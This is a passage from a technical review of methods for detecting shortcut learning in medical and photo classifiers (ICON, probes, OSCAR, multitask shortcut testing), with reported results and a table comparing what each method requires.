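One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. ICON attributed more of the final output's variance to sex than to any other concept, and almost no additional variance to binge drinking itself. A probe also ranked sex highly, but it assigned importance to binge drinking and several health measures too. When the researchers trained a new network on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, its accuracy was 53.3%. This suggests that most of the original network's above-chance performance depended on the correlation, though the evidence comes from a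 different network. ICON's rule for shared variance could also have exaggerated the role of sex in the original network, because sex has wide effects on the brain and binge drinking is self-reported.

The other network predicted age with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age and less than 1% to other concepts. The probe ranked employment status, sex and reaction time highest after age. To find out which method was right, the researchers ran two checks on each method's top five concepts, eight distinct concepts in all.

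In one check they resampled the test data so that a concept no longer correlated with age, and looked for a rise in error. The average error changed by at most 0.069 years for the six concepts they could test, and no change was statistically significant. Neither method's top choice was among the six. They couldn't construct the data for employment status, for example, because the youngest age groups contained no retired people.

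The other check tested whether the prediction still tracked a concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. It did for scan date, reaction time and drinking frequency, which were also ICON's top three. Blood pressure narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.0065 against a limit of 0.0063, so the two checks agree a little less closely than this suggests. Both measure only associations.

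About 22% of this network's output variance remained unexplained, far more than all the flagged concepts together account for. It could come from an unlabelled nuisance or from a nonlinear effect of a labelled one. ICON assumes that the layer encodes each concept linearly, and it cannot detect concepts outside its list. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests.

### Shortcuts made by skewed sampling

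Researchers can also plant a shortcut by choosing which images to train on, without editing any of them. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues built a set of 10,000 chest X-rays. In all but 50, the patient was either a woman with fluid around the lungs or a man without it. They made similar sets for hair colour and gender in celebrity photographs, and for Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans.

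The OSCAR method compares three networks: the one under audit, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the sensitive attribute, such as sex. For each network, it divides saliency maps into regions, ranks the regions by importance in every test image, and takes each region's median rank. It then removes from the other two rankings whatever the balanced network's ranking predicts, and correlates what remains. A high partial correlation means the audited network departs from the balanced one by giving weight to regions that help predict sex.

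With the most skewed data, this correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for the photographs, 0.76 to 0.92 for the chest X-rays and 0.89 for the brain scans. As Achara and colleagues added more images that broke the pattern, up to 40% of the training set, the correlation fell toward zero for the X-rays and became negative for the photographs. The method therefore responds to partial dependence, which Adebayo and colleagues' benchmark leaves out.

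Probes again failed to track the shortcut. For one type of network, a probe could decode a patient's sex from the X-ray features with an AUC of 0.924 after the most skewed training and 0.909 after balanced training. Removing the direction that encoded the sensitive attribute didn't affect the biased networks' classification performance, which suggests that linear removal can also miss a shortcut.

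The researchers also weakened the contribution of the suspect regions inside a network and strengthened that of the task-related regions. For one network trained on the celebrity photographs, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they shuffled the region map, accuracy averaged about 21%, so the improvement depended on where the regions were. For the chest X-rays, the same method raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network and lowered it from 34.6% to 33.4% in another.

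OSCAR has the weaknesses of saliency maps, and it needs aligned images. It also detects agreement only about where the evidence is, so a high correlation may be hard to interpret if the signs of disease and of sex lie in the same part of the chest.

Unequal accuracy between groups does not prove a model is using a shortcut. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a test based on multitask learning, in which one network learns several tasks together, and applied it to radiology and dermatology. In some cases they found that shortcut learning was not responsible for the unfairness, so removing the suspected shortcut would not have addressed the cause.

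### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

A planted tag is easy to detect because it looks the same in every image and often predicts the label almost perfectly. A natural nuisance may be faint, vary from image to image and occur with other nuisances. A method that misses a planted artifact in a network that relies on it heavily is therefore unlikely to be dependable elsewhere, but success with a bright tag is little evidence that the method can detect a scanner's noise. Skewed sampling gives more realistic shortcuts, but it is harder to confirm that the model uses them, because no one can change only the patient's sex in an X-ray and count how many predictions change.

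The choice of layer can also affect what a check finds. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) blended handwritten digits into the corners of small photographs so that the digit predicted the class. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on the altered images and others on clean ones. No single block accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. Early layers mostly encoded the planted digit, while later layers mostly lost features of the object itself. Checking one layer may therefore reveal only part of the problem, and looking only for the digit will miss the lost features.

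The methods also differ in what the auditor must have before starting:

| Method | Must the auditor name the nuisance? | Labels or examples | Extra training | Access to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the artifact and rerun | Yes | Images without the artifact | None | Outputs only |
| Saliency map | No, but the user must recognize it | Images that contain it | None | Gradients |
| TCAV | Yes | Images with and without it | A linear classifier | Activations and gradients |
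| Influential training images | No, but the user must recognize it | A test image that contains it, and the training set | A simpler copy of the network, in Adebayo and colleagues' version | Activations |
| ICON | Yes, along with other likely concepts | A few hundred fully labelled images | None | Activations |
| OSCAR | Yes | Attribute labels for the training and test images | Two more networks | Whatever the saliency method needs |
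| Multitask shortcut testing | Yes | Attribute labels | Multitask networks | Control of training |

If the auditor can insert the nuisance convincingly, doing so takes the least effort and is the only option in the table that tests functional dependence directly. ICON suits a finished network and a nuisance that nobody can edit, such as a patient's income. OSCAR suits a developer who still has the training data and wants to know which part of the image is responsible.
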